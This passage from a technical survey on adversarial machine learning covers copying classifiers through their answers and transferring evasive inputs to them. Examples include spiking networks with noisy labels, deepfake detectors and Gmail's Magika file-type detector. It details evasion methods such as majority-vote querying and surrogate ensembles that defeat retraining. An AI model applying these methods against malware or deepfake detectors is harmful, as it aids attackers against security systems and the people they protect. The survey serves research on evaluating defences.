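On chest X-rays, fidelity stayed near 96% at every setting. Discrepancy was below 4.4%, but ambiguity rose from about 30% to over 70%. On a task of predicting from census data whether people had moved house, ambiguity was between 40% and 100% at the mildest settings, although discrepancy was close to zero and fidelity was almost perfect.

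Ambiguity grows with the number of versions, so a high figure need not mean that any one version differs much from the reference copy. If each of 5,000 versions changed a random 0.1% of the labels, ambiguity would be 99%, even though each version would agree with the reference copy on 99.9% of them. An attacker normally uses one copy, so discrepancy is the more relevant measure, and it was often small. Versions of one trained network also probably differ less from each other than separately trained networks do.

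Small differences on ordinary inputs can still matter for evasion, because attack inputs are unusual. Copies of the clothing classifier that shared the victim's starting weights and order of training data had almost the same fidelity on test images as copies that shared neither, but on altered images their fidelity was 73.6%, compared with 67.1% for the others. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) also finds noticeable differences in transfer between surrogates that differ only in their random starting weights. Baltz and colleagues did not test attacks on their copies and list transferability among the open questions.

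### A victim with noisy answers

These victims always give the same label to the same input. If the labels for an input vary, even a perfect copy can't match all of them.

Suppose a noisy detector labels a certain file malicious 80% of the time. A surrogate that always labels the file malicious matches the detector's answer 80% of the time, and no surrogate can do better. Querying the detector twice gives the same label only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so the best surrogate matches the detector's answer more often than a second query would.

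Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, turn this limit into a measure called output consistency. If p_c(x) is the chance that the victim gives input x the label c, then

output consistency = average over x of max_c p_c(x)

If the victim gives three files their most likely labels 100%, 90% and 60% of the time, its output consistency on those files is the average, 83%. This is the highest expected fidelity any copy can have on them if the tester queries the victim once per file. A copy with a fidelity of 75% would have reached 90% of that maximum. Moshruba and Parsa estimate output consistency from 25 queries per input. Their estimate is slightly too high, because they use the same 25 answers to identify the most frequent label and to measure how often it occurs.

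Their noisy victims are spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses ("spikes") rather than continuous values. The network reads an image over ten time steps, and at each step every pixel produces a spike with a probability equal to its brightness. A pixel at 30% brightness produces three spikes on average but might produce one or five. The network therefore receives a slightly different image at each query, and the label it returns can change if the image lies near the decision boundary, as if the boundary had shifted at random.

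For comparison, they trained an ordinary, deterministic network with the same layers for each of three image collections. All figures are in percent.

| Images | Accuracy, deterministic victim | Accuracy, spiking victim | Output consistency, test images | Output consistency, random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.5 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 63.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 92.5 | 90.3 | 95.9 | 83.9 |
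| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 80.2 | 72.6 | 80.9 | 54.7 |

The noise often changes the label on random images but almost never on real digits. An attacker who moves away from real images to find the boundary is therefore likely to collect much noisier labels than one who queries only real images.

### Copying the spiking networks

Moshruba and Parsa ran four attacks on each victim, all with 100 seed images and 102,400 queries and using only the label from each answer. The attacks differ in how they build new queries:

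- "One step" is the method of Papernot and colleagues.
- "Small steps" takes five smaller steps away from the victim's current label.
- "Random class" takes eleven steps towards a randomly chosen class.
- "Colour" makes random changes to brightness or colour and needs no gradients.

They then crafted attack images on each finished surrogate and sent each image to the victim once. Each pair in the table lists the deterministic victim's result first and the spiking victim's second. All numbers are percentages averaged over three runs.

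| Images | Attack | Agreement, test images | Agreement, random images | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | One step | 96.1 / 90.3 | 60.0 / 37.8 | 52.7 / 24.5 | 11.4 / 1.9 |
| MNIST | Small steps | 87.0 / 90.9 | 21.1 / 35.2 | 12.0 / 34.2 | 1.0 / 3.7 |
| MNIST | Random class | 98.4 / 91.3 | 62.1 / 38.3 | 71.2 / 69.4 | 50.3 / 15.4 |
| MNIST | Colour | 83.4 / 88.1 | 30.9 / 14.7 | 25.2 / 34.6 | 6.6 / 4.9 |
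| Fashion-MNIST | One step | 77.5 / 77.8 | 66.3 / 58.6 | 84.0 / 54.4 | 27.9 / 5.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Small steps | 78.7 / 77.1 | 35.1 / 12.5 | 73.3 / 54.0 | 24.3 / 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random class | 80.7 / 79.2 | 66.6 / 67.7 | 85.5 / 77.9 | 53.7 / 21.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Colour | 72.8 / 73.5 | 63.2 / 17.1 | 63.5 / 51.4 | 12.1 / 10.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | One step | 24.4 / 26.9 | 65.4 / 18.0 | 43.7 / 30.6 | 2.3 / 4.2 |
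| CIFAR-10 | Small steps | 22.6 / 28.9 | 62.9 / 19.4 | 46.7 / 30.1 | 2.8 / 4.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random class | 24.9 / 38.2 | 60.3 / 22.5 | 50.5 / 40.5 | 4.7 / 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour | 30.7 / 35.4 | 14.6 / 37.3 | 51.0 / 40.8 | 6.4 / 7.0 |

On test images, the copies of the spiking victims were usually about as faithful as the others, and were clearly worse in only two of the twelve cases, both on MNIST. On random images, agreement with the spiking victims was 19 percentage points lower on average. Most of that gap comes from noise in the victims' answers rather than poor copying. Dividing each agreement figure by the victim's output consistency reduces the average gap to 4 points. On CIFAR-10, three of the four attacks still show a large gap after this correction, but no attack produced a good copy of either victim there.

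**Targeted transfer** fell by 54% on average in relative terms, but the size of the fall varied a lot. The "random class" attacks on the two easier datasets account for about 60% of the total fall. On CIFAR-10, targeted transfer was very low for both victim models.

Untargeted transfer was lower for the spiking victim in nine of the twelve cases and about the same in one. In the other two, both on MNIST, it rose from 12.0% to 34.2% with small steps and from 25.2% to 34.6% with colour changes.

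Moshruba and Parsa suggest that these two rises may come from random label changes, since they count a success whenever the victim labels the altered image differently from the original. Noise on the original images can't be the reason, because with an output consistency of 99.7%, two queries of the same unaltered digit would differ at most 0.6% of the time. But an attack could move a digit so close to the boundary that the victim might mislabel it on a third of submissions. This would be a real gain for the attacker, and the net transfer rate would count it, because the victim hardly ever mislabels the original.

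Another possible explanation is that the attacker had a better copy of the spiking victim. In both cases, the surrogate agreed with the spiking victim on more test images than its counterpart did with the deterministic victim.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, noise in the victim's answers to unaltered images matters a lot. An output consistency of 80.9% means that two queries of the same unaltered photograph give different labels between 19% and 38% of the time. An attack that changed nothing would therefore have a success rate in that range, and the reported rates for the spiking victim are only 30% to 41%. Much of the reported transfer is probably due to this noise rather than to the attack.

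The comparison between the two kinds of victim also can't isolate the effect of noise, because the surrogates had the same architecture as the deterministic victims but not the spiking ones. A spiking victim that reads its input without randomness would have shown how much the spiking units matter on their own, but the study doesn't include one.

### Asking five times

Moshruba and Parsa ran a cleaner test for the one-step attack on MNIST, keeping the victim the same and removing most of the noise from the attacker's training labels. The attacker sends every input five times and keeps the most frequent label. Repeated queries count towards the same budget of 102,400, which leaves at most 20,480 distinct inputs.

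| Victim and attacker | Agreement, test images | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, one query per input | 96.1 | 52.7 | 11.4 |
| Spiking, one query per input | 90.3 | 24.5 | 1.9 |
| Spiking, majority of five | 90.2 | 63.6 | 12.0 |

Voting returned targeted transfer to the level measured against the deterministic victim and raised untargeted transfer above it. The victim's answers to the attack images were still noisy, because the tester submitted each image only once. In this experiment, the noise therefore protected the victim mainly by making the copy worse, and it gave little protection once the attacker had a good copy.

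The two rows for the spiking victim are also the clearest evidence that fidelity on ordinary inputs predicts transfer poorly. Agreement on test images differed by at most 0.1 percentage points, while targeted transfer differed by a factor of six. Cleaner labels improved the copy on inputs unlike the test images.

Even with voting, the copy agreed with the spiking victim on only 90.2% of test images, compared with 96.1% for the deterministic victim. Noisy labels on real digits can't explain this gap, because the spiking victim's answers there are 99.7% consistent. The spiking victim also treats negative pixel values as zero, which the copy doesn't, but the same mismatch exists on Fashion-MNIST, where there is no such gap. Moshruba and Parsa do not identify the cause.

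More queries without voting didn't help either. In separate runs, the copy of the deterministic victim reached 89.8% agreement after 800 queries. The copy of the spiking victim peaked at 89.6% after 12,800 queries, then got worse in two of three runs. This late decline disappeared with voting, which suggests noisy labels had been building up as the artificial images moved further from real digits.

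The claim that an attacker can largely overcome the noise is based on this one combination of attack and image collection. Moshruba and Parsa did not try voting with the "random class" attack, where the noisy victim had the largest advantage in targeted transfer.

### How much a vote helps

Call an answer right if it is the victim's most likely label for that input, whether or not it is the true class. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, at least three of five are right with probability

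10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 0.8, the majority of five answers is right with probability 0.942, so voting reduces the share of wrong labels from 20% to about 6%. At p = 0.6, the probability is only 0.683. With more than two classes, the vote does at least this well, because two right answers can win if the three wrong ones are all different.

Voting is least effective close to the decision boundary, where p approaches one half. To get 94% of the labels right at p = 0.6, the attacker needs a majority vote over about 60 answers instead of five. The number of answers needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between p and one half, so the attacker needs about four times as many queries when that distance is halved.

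An attacker can save some queries by stopping as soon as three answers agree. For a two-class victim, this always gives the same result as a majority vote of five. Stopping early takes 3.6 queries on average at p = 0.8, and three for an input with almost no noise.

### When repetition fails

A victim could make its noise the same every time by computing its "random" numbers from the input itself, or by storing its first answer and returning it whenever the same input comes back. Five queries with the same input then give five identical labels, so voting can't remove the noise. The attacker could send slightly different versions of the input instead, but this helps only if the noise differs between them. Repeating the noise also hurts the defender, because an evasive input that works once will then work every time.

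Voting over repeated queries uses up a limited budget. With 1,000 queries, voting over five answers per input leaves only 200 distinct inputs, and the loss of variety may outweigh the benefit of cleaner labels. Repeated queries are also easy for an operator to notice. Juuti and colleagues built a detector that looks for unnatural patterns in a client's successive queries, and it detected all the earlier copying attacks they tested without false alarms. But Moshruba and Parsa point out that an attacker who owns the device running the victim model can query it without being watched.

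A defender can deliberately change the answers to harm the copy instead of adding random noise. In *ADS-C* (2026), a defence of this kind reduced a copy's agreement with the victim from 83% to 52% on CIFAR-10. Averaging removes random errors but not a change that always pushes the same way. In its standard form, though, this defence never changes the top label, so it would not affect an attacker who trains on labels alone, as in the spiking-network study.

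## Why attacks made on the copy also fool the original

A surrogate can agree with the victim on most ordinary inputs and still produce attacks that rarely transfer. The same attacks can also fool two networks trained on separate data, even though neither is a copy of the other. Researchers have proposed three main explanations for transfer: the two models' decision boundaries lie close together, their gradients point in similar directions, or both models rely on the same fragile patterns in the data. All three can be true at once, but they imply different results when the victim's boundary moves.

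### Nearby boundaries

The argument from nearby boundaries is purely geometric.

1. An attack pushes an input past the surrogate's boundary by some distance.
2. Along the same straight line, the gap between the surrogate's boundary and the victim's is small.
3. An input that overshoots the surrogate's boundary by more than this gap therefore crosses the victim's boundary too.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tested the second premise by measuring the gap. They started from an unmodified input x and moved in a fixed direction d, in steps of 0.05, until the model f changed its label. This gives the distance

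D(f) = the smallest ε > 0 for which f(x + ε·d) ≠ f(x)

and the gap between two models along that line is |D(f₁) − D(f₂)|.

Suppose the victim is the two-feature malware detector from the first section, the malicious program is at (9, 2), and the surrogate has learned the slightly different score 0.8·x₁ − 0.6·x₂ − 4.2. The shortest path across the surrogate's boundary lowers x₁ by 0.8 and raises x₂ by 0.6 for each unit of distance.

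| Distance moved | Program | Surrogate's score | Victim's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (9, 2) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (7.4, 3.2) | −0.2 | 0.08 |
| 3 | (6.6, 3.8) | −1.2 | −0.88 |

The program crosses the surrogate's boundary after moving 1.8 units and the victim's 0.28 units later, at 2.08. Moving the program 2 units therefore fools only the surrogate, while moving it 3 units fools both.

Tramèr and colleagues measured these distances for a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, on handwritten digits and on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps. They measured in three directions: towards an attack input, towards the nearest test input of another class, and towards a random input that the model assigns to another class. For most pairs of models, the gap between their boundaries was smaller than the distance from the input to the boundary in all three directions.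 The results in the last two directions show that the models resemble each other more generally, whereas a small gap in the attack direction alone would show little more than that the attack transfers.

The decision boundaries of two neural networks trained on digits were 0.32 apart on average in the attack direction. The surrogate's boundary was 1.64 away from the image on average, so a typical attack had to move an image by about 1.96 to cross both. The attacks moved images by 5, equivalent to changing every pixel by 18% of the brightness scale. Against an adversarially trained victim, the gap grew to 0.63, which was still far too small to stop the attacks.

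Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adversarial training hardly moves the boundary, but this applies to the early form they tested. The 2020 form stopped nearly all transferred attacks in Djilani and colleagues' experiments. Some inputs also had unusually large gaps that the averages don't show. The gaps were much larger in attack directions computed on the support vector machine, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to their implementation of that model.

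#### How large the shared region is

If an attack input lay in a narrow pocket, a small shift in the boundary could easily stop it from working. To measure how wide the regions of attack inputs are, Tramèr and colleagues looked for many mutually perpendicular changes that each fool the same model. If the boundary is locally straight, a step crosses it when the cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient is at least α, the distance to the boundary divided by the length of the step. At most 1/α² perpendicular directions can meet this condition. For example, if the boundary is 1 unit away and the step is 5 units long, α is 0.2 and the maximum is 25 directions.

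For two fully connected networks, they found 44 such directions per digit on the surrogate, and 25 also fooled the victim. Random mixtures of the changes fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the victim 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, they found 15 directions on the surrogate and only two transferred, but random mixtures still fooled the victim 63% of the time.

Accurate models have similar boundaries partly because they all have to separate the same classes. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by altering inputs without using a surrogate. They averaged the inputs in each class, then moved every input in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. They prove that this fools a model on some inputs under two main conditions: the model's final layer separates the class averages, and its earlier layers roughly preserve the direction between them.

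When the task was to tell 3s from 7s, a shift of length 4 reduced the accuracy of a linear model from 98.2% to 39% and that of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%. The accuracy of a convolutional network, which didn't meet the second condition, fell only from 99.9% to 76%. On the Android apps, the same method changed fewer than ten of 1,000 features on average and reduced accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network. Flipping ten features at random caused no extra errors.

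#### Two vulnerable models that share no attacks

Tramèr and colleagues constructed a counterexample to the idea that any two accurate models share their weaknesses if both are easy to fool. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pairs of pixels, to tell 3s from 7s. Both were over 98% accurate, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time.

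They then changed two pixels in the centre of every image. The two pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s, so their product identified the digit perfectly. A linear model can't compute a product, so it continued to use the shape of the digit, whereas the quadratic model relied on the product.

Both models were still easy to fool, but by different changes. Altering the shape in the usual way fooled the linear model, and reversing the sign of the product fooled the quadratic one. Neither attack transferred, and fooling both models required both changes. The data is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves like this. Still, the example shows that transfer depends on what the two models have learned, and that a surrogate of the wrong type may be unable to learn the features the victim uses. An attacker who can query the victim could try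 a more flexible surrogate.

#### A victim that moves

If nearby boundaries explain transfer, then whether moving the victim's boundary changes an attack's outcome depends on the attack input's depth. In the example, the program that moved by 3 units has a depth of 0.88. If the victim's boundary shifts by 0.5 to catch more programs, this one still gets through, but a shift of 1.0 catches it. The program that moved by 2 units has a depth of −0.08, so the victim detects it, but a shift of only 0.1 in the other direction would let it through.

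### Aligned gradients

Demontis and colleagues use the angle between the two models' gradients to explain why a direction chosen on the surrogate should lead towards the victim's boundary. The gap between the two boundaries doesn't explain this.

1. Close to the unmodified input, the victim's loss is roughly linear.
2. The attack moves the input along the surrogate's gradient, because that raises the surrogate's loss fastest.
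3. If the victim's gradient points in a similar direction, the same move also raises the victim's loss.

Write Lₛ for the surrogate's loss and Lᵥ for the victim's. By the first premise, a small change δ gives

Lᵥ(x + δ) ≈ Lᵥ(x) + δ·∇Lᵥ

where δ·∇Lᵥ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Among all changes of length ε, the one that raises the surrogate's loss most is

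δ = ε·∇Lₛ / ‖∇Lₛ‖

where ‖∇Lₛ‖ is the length of the surrogate's gradient. Substituting this into the first formula gives the rise in the victim's loss:

ε·(∇Lₛ·∇Lᵥ) / ‖∇Lₛ‖ = ε·‖∇Lᵥ‖·cos θ

θ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. A white-box attacker uses the victim's own gradient, so cos θ = 1 and the victim's loss rises by ε·‖∇Lᵥ‖. An attack through the surrogate therefore achieves a fraction cos θ of the white-box effect.

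In the two-feature example, both gradients have length 1, and the cosine of the angle θ between them is 0.6·0.8 + 0.8·0.6 = 0.96. A step of size ε = 3 lowers the victim's score by 2.88, from 2.0 to −0.88, as in the table. For a linear victim, the attack succeeds when ε·cos θ is larger than the margin, so the angle between the gradients determines the gap between the boundaries.

An attack can transfer even with a small cosine when there are many features. With a cosine of 0.25, the attacker needs a step four times as long as a white-box attacker's. A random direction among 784 pixels has a cosine of about 1/√784, or 0.04, and is as likely to lower the victim's loss as to raise it.

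#### What makes a good surrogate

Demontis and colleagues derive three measures from this analysis:

- Gradient size is the length of the victim's gradient, ‖∇Lᵥ‖. A larger gradient means that the same step does more damage, whatever the surrogate.
- Gradient alignment is the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's.
- Loss variability is the variance of the surrogate's loss at the attack input when the surrogate is retrained on different samples of data. If it is high, the attack may exploit a peculiarity of one training set that the victim doesn't share.

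Gradient size and loss variability are comparable only between models of the same type. Multiplying a linear classifier's score by ten makes its gradient ten times as large but doesn't move its boundary.

They tested the measures on images of 8s and 9s and on the Android apps in DREBIN. For each of six types of classifier, they trained a simple and a complex version. The simple random forests had shallower trees. The other simple versions had stronger regularisation, a training penalty that stops a model from fitting its data too closely. On the digits, the surrogate and the victim learned from separate sets of 5,900 images, and the attacker made no queries. On the apps, the attack could only add features, to avoid breaking the malware.

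Simple victims had smaller gradients and were harder to fool than complex victims of the same type. Simple surrogates produced attacks that transferred better. Their loss varied less between training sets, and their gradients were better aligned with the victims' on average. This held even when the surrogates trained on only a fifth of the data. Gradient alignment also correlated with how much of the white-box attack's success the transferred attack achieved. An attacker can't measure alignment without the victim's gradient. They can choose a strongly regularised surrogate, but fooling a simple surrogate takes larger, more visible changes.

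This explanation doesn't cover random forests, because they have no gradient. On the digits, small changes crafted on most other models still fooled them. For example, one tree tested whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Random forests were much more robust on the Android apps, where the attack changed only a few features and rarely affected every tree.

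#### Later tests of alignment

Later results give less support to gradient alignment as a predictor. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) studies a common method for improving transfer, randomly resizing the image at each step of the attack. In eight pairs of surrogate and victim, alignment at the unmodified image had no clear association with which images the resizing helped or harmed. Alignment averaged over the attack's ten steps had a weak association in all eight pairs, and the victim's margin, summed over the same steps, had a stronger one. The formula describes one small step from the unmodified input, so it is unsurprising that the rest of the path matters too.

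*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) attacks radar signal classifiers and finds that the attack whose gradients were best aligned with the victims' for nearly the whole run did not transfer best. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) finds no significant correlation between alignment and the damage done by transferred attacks. The reported correlation of 0.20 and p-value of 0.70 correspond to only about six pairs of models, so this is weak evidence against a link. Stronger evidence is that the attacks affected two victims whose gradients were no better aligned with the surrogates' than random directions would be.

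The advice to choose a simple, smooth surrogate also has limits. *Defense That Attacks* attributes the strong transfer from adversarially trained surrogates to their reliance on more general image features. But *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranks 68 defended classifiers by their resistance to white-box attacks and finds that the more robust ones aren't consistently better surrogates. The two results are compatible because the first compares defended surrogates with ordinary ones, while the second compares defended surrogates with each other.

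Sliding the victim's boundary without turning it changes how far the attack has to move but not the direction of the gradient. Turning the boundary away from the surrogate's makes the attack's direction less accurate. If the victim's boundary in the example turned 30 degrees further from the surrogate's while the margin stayed at 2.0, the cosine would fall from 0.96 to 0.69, and the shortest successful step would grow from 2.08 to 2.89. An operator who only resets a threshold slides the boundary, whereas retraining can also turn it.

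### Shared predictive features

It is not obvious why the gradients of two networks with different architectures should align. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) looks for the reason in the data.

1. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.
2. Real data contains patterns that predict the label well but that a small change to the input can reverse.
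3. Models trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns.
4. A change that reverses such a pattern for one model therefore misleads the others.

Here a "feature" is any numerical function f(x) of the input, rather than a single measurement such as a pixel. Ilyas and colleagues consider two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and call a feature useful if y·f(x) is positive on average over the data. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input, and non-robust otherwise.

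In their main experiment, they trained a classifier on images that all appeared to have the wrong label. They slightly altered each small photograph in CIFAR-10 so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labeled it with that class. A photograph of a cat might still look like a cat but have the label "deer". Finally, they trained a new network on these images and tested it on unmodified photographs with correct labels.

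When the wrong class was chosen at random, the new network was 63.3% accurate, compared with 95.3% for ordinary training and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, the wrong class depended on the true one, so every cat was labelled a deer, for example. A network that learned from the visible shapes would call ordinary cats deer. The new network was still right 43.7% of the time, so it must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also helps to classify real photographs.

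To connect this with transfer, they trained five architectures on the images from the stricter version. The better an architecture learned from the alterations, the more often attacks made on the original network also fooled ordinary networks with that architecture. Shared features would produce this relationship, although there are only five data points.

#### Objections

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, notes that the alterations may also contain faint traces of robust features. In one experiment with random wrong labels, these could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. The stricter version is less open to this objection because its robust features point to the wrong class. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and obtained accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%, so the effect is real but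 its size varies.

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) showed that attacks don't have to use shared features. He searched for changes that made one network choose the wrong class while ten others still chose the right one. The resulting images fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time, but fooled a newly trained network with the same architecture only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for an ordinary attack. When he repeated the mislabelling experiment with his images, the resulting network was only 2.5% accurate on ordinary photographs.

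In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept that such attacks exist. They argue that the result strengthens the link between features and transfer, because a new network learns nothing useful from the attacks that don't transfer. They seem right about transfer. Nakkiran's result refutes the claim that all attacks exploit shared features, but Ilyas and colleagues say they never made that claim.

Crawford and colleagues measured how common the two types of attack are. They call an attack a bug if it fools one network but barely changes the output of four others that differ only in their random starting weights. By their loosest criterion, bugs made up 39.6% of the successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network at ε = 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. Larger changes thus mostly exploit shared features. They also tend to go further past the boundary, so we would expect the same trend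 under the geometric explanation, and these figures can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations.

Researchers also disagree about what the shared features are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features are much less useful to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of an image. They see the features as shortcuts specific to one way of training. Such shortcuts would still explain why attacks transfer between two classifiers trained on labels, as the surrogate and the original usually are.

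Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose a different mechanism. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlaps cause little trouble on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once so that their small effects add up. In small artificial networks, more superposition made attacks more damaging, and adversarial training reduced the superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not vary superposition directly in a real network, and their main experiments test how vulnerable a single network is rather than whether attacks transfer.

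The same attack can fool two models even if they represent nothing in the same way internally. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute the same function in different ways. Any attack on the input transfers perfectly, because both networks give the same output for every input. An attack that alters the internal activations usually doesn't transfer, because the same activations represent different things in each network. This may be why similarity between activations predicts transfer inconsistently.

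#### Which attacks survive a small disturbance

If shared features explain transfer, moving the boundary shouldn't help much as long as the victim still relies on those features. Attacks that exploit a peculiarity of one network should be more fragile, and Crawford and colleagues have evidence of this. They altered attack images with the small random rotations, crops and colour changes that the network had seen during training. Afterwards, 95.1% of the ordinary attack images kept the label that the attacker wanted, while 85.7% of the images designed not to transfer went back to their original label.

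Those disturbances changed the image rather than the boundary, so they are only indirect evidence of how noise in the victim would affect attacks. But they suggest that such noise would be most effective against the attacks least likely to transfer anyway, because an attack that transfers from the surrogate to the victim has already worked despite one change of boundary.

### Sixty deepfake detectors

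In the most systematic recent study, published in September 2026, Mamede and colleagues varied the similarity between surrogate and victim one property at a time. They trained 60 deepfake detectors, combining six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (on everyday objects or on faces) and five sets of manipulated images. They then altered 2,000 fake images to fool each detector and tested the altered images on all the others, giving 3,540 surrogate-victim pairs for each attack.

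They used two attacks, both limited to ε = 8/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks. CW-EOT is designed to find a change that still works after small random rotations, shifts, rescaling and noise, and that moves the input past the decision boundary by a set amount. Each attack fooled the surrogate it was run on more than 99.7% of the time, but on average AutoAttack transferred only 7.2% of the time and CW-EOT 19.5%.

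The table shows how many percentage points the transfer rate rises when the surrogate and victim share a property. Each comparison holds the other measured properties fixed.

| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type of architecture | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight effects are statistically significant, but their order of importance depends on the attack. Having the same architecture matters most for AutoAttack, while having the same pretraining and training data matters most for CW-EOT. So no single measure of similarity between two models can predict how well every attack will transfer between them.

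Mamede and colleagues suggest that detectors with the same architecture have similar boundaries close to an image, while detectors trained on the same data learn similar features. CW-EOT would then favour shared features. That fits Crawford and colleagues' results, because an attack that has to survive random changes to the image can't easily rely on bugs that those changes undo. But CW-EOT is also designed to push images deeper past the boundary, which could explain its higher average transfer rate without shared features. The study didn't measure gradients or internal representations, and it trained each combination only once, so its results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

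The low averages also understate what an attacker with several surrogates could do. For each image, Mamede and colleagues checked whether any version from any surrogate fooled the victim, excluding surrogates that had the victim's architecture or had trained on all of its manipulated images. At least one version worked for 64.5% of the images on average. When they excluded only the victim itself, the figure was 96.4%. These are upper limits, because the attacker would need the victim's outputs to find out which of up to 118 versions of an image works.

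## When the victim's boundary has moved once and stays put

After an attacker has copied a classifier, the operator can cause a fixed shift in the original's decision boundary, for example by retraining the original or running it on cheaper hardware that rounds numbers differently. The shift gives some protection against attacks made on the old copy. How much depends mainly on how far past the boundary the attack inputs lie and whether the attacker has prepared for the change.

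### Retraining from another random start

Retraining a neural network on the same data from new random weights changes its boundary slightly. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), Katzir and Elovici measured how many attacks such a change stops. They trained one digit classifier as the surrogate and 100 others as victims that differed from it only in their starting weights. They made 100 attack images from each of 1,000 digits. On average, an attack image fooled 8% of the victims. With a larger network and photographs from CIFAR-10, the average was 36%.

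The attack itself probably explains much of this. It moves along the surrogate's boundary in search of a small change, so its images barely cross the boundary even on the surrogate. It also tends to end at points where that boundary happens to be close to the original image. A retrained network's boundary need not be unusually close in the same places, so the images often fail to cross it. Changing the model does not always help the defender, however, as the same digit images fooled random forests 74% of the time.

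It was also hard to predict which images would transfer. Katzir and Elovici trained a second CIFAR-10 surrogate from different starting weights and made a matching set of attacks on it. The two surrogates led to the same outcome 80% of the time, but mostly because both attacks failed. Among images that fooled at least one victim, the outcomes matched only 27% of the time. Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is of little use to an attacker who can't risk a single failure. That seems right for someone with one attempt and one surrogate, but many attackers can submit several files or train several surrogates.

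### A production file-type detector

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) tested both options on Magika, a neural network that Gmail used to identify an attachment's type and send it to a suitable malware scanner. Google had published the network's weights, which gave attackers full access to it. The simplest remedy was to retrain the network and keep the new version private.

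The test set had 1,130 files, ten for each of 113 file types. An attack succeeded if the detector got the file's type wrong. With ten changed bytes, attacks made on one surrogate trained from a different random seed succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% for attacks made with full access.

Much of this protection disappeared when the attacker trained more surrogates from different seeds and looked for changes that fooled all of them at once. One extra surrogate helped noticeably, and with many of them the attack succeeded almost as often as with full access. A change that fools many networks can't depend on the peculiarities of one random start, so it will probably fool another network too. The attacker can therefore succeed without knowing where the boundary has moved, as long as the surrogates sample enough of the places where it could be.

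Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern with larger changes to the detector:

- **A different architecture** made transfer harder than a different seed alone, but using a varied set of surrogates made it easier again.
- **Hiding which parts of the file the detector reads** also reduced transfer. An attacker with up to 4,096 surrogates, each reading slightly different parts, still succeeded more than 90% of the time. One who could also query the detector to narrow down the options needed fewer surrogates.
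- **Separating the gradients** meant training the public network so that its gradients pointed away from the private one's. This weakened attacks made on the public network alone, but less so once the attacker trained further surrogates in the same way.

Adversarial training worked only against changes no larger than those used in training. Accuracy on unmodified inputs fell from 99% to 97% when the training covered changes of ten bytes, and to below 90% when it covered fifteen.

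The defence that Google deployed uses a secret key and a single round of AES encryption to scramble the input before the network reads it. An attacker who trained 512 surrogates with other keys and changed 50 bytes succeeded only about 20% of the time, and Nasr and colleagues suspect that some of those successes were ordinary errors. The key has far too many possible values for an attacker to sample, unlike the choice of which bytes to read. But the surrogates learned from files similar to the detector's training data, so the 20% doesn't measure how well the key would protect against a copy trained on the deployed detector's answers.

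### Arithmetic that is wrong in the same way every time

An operator can also keep the weights the same and move the boundary with an approximate multiplier, a circuit that saves energy by computing products slightly inaccurately.

A chip can multiply two binary numbers by adding up shifted copies of one of them, column by column. The circuit that does this, a full adder, takes two bits A and B and a carry bit C from another column. It outputs their total as a sum bit and a new carry bit, which counts double. One approximate version simply outputs

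sum = B, carry = A

The result equals 2A + B instead of A + B + C, so the error is A − C. The total is right for four of the eight possible inputs and off by one for the other four. The same input always produces the same error, whereas an undervolted detector can make a different error each time. The boundary therefore moves to a new fixed position, with some parts moving farther than others.

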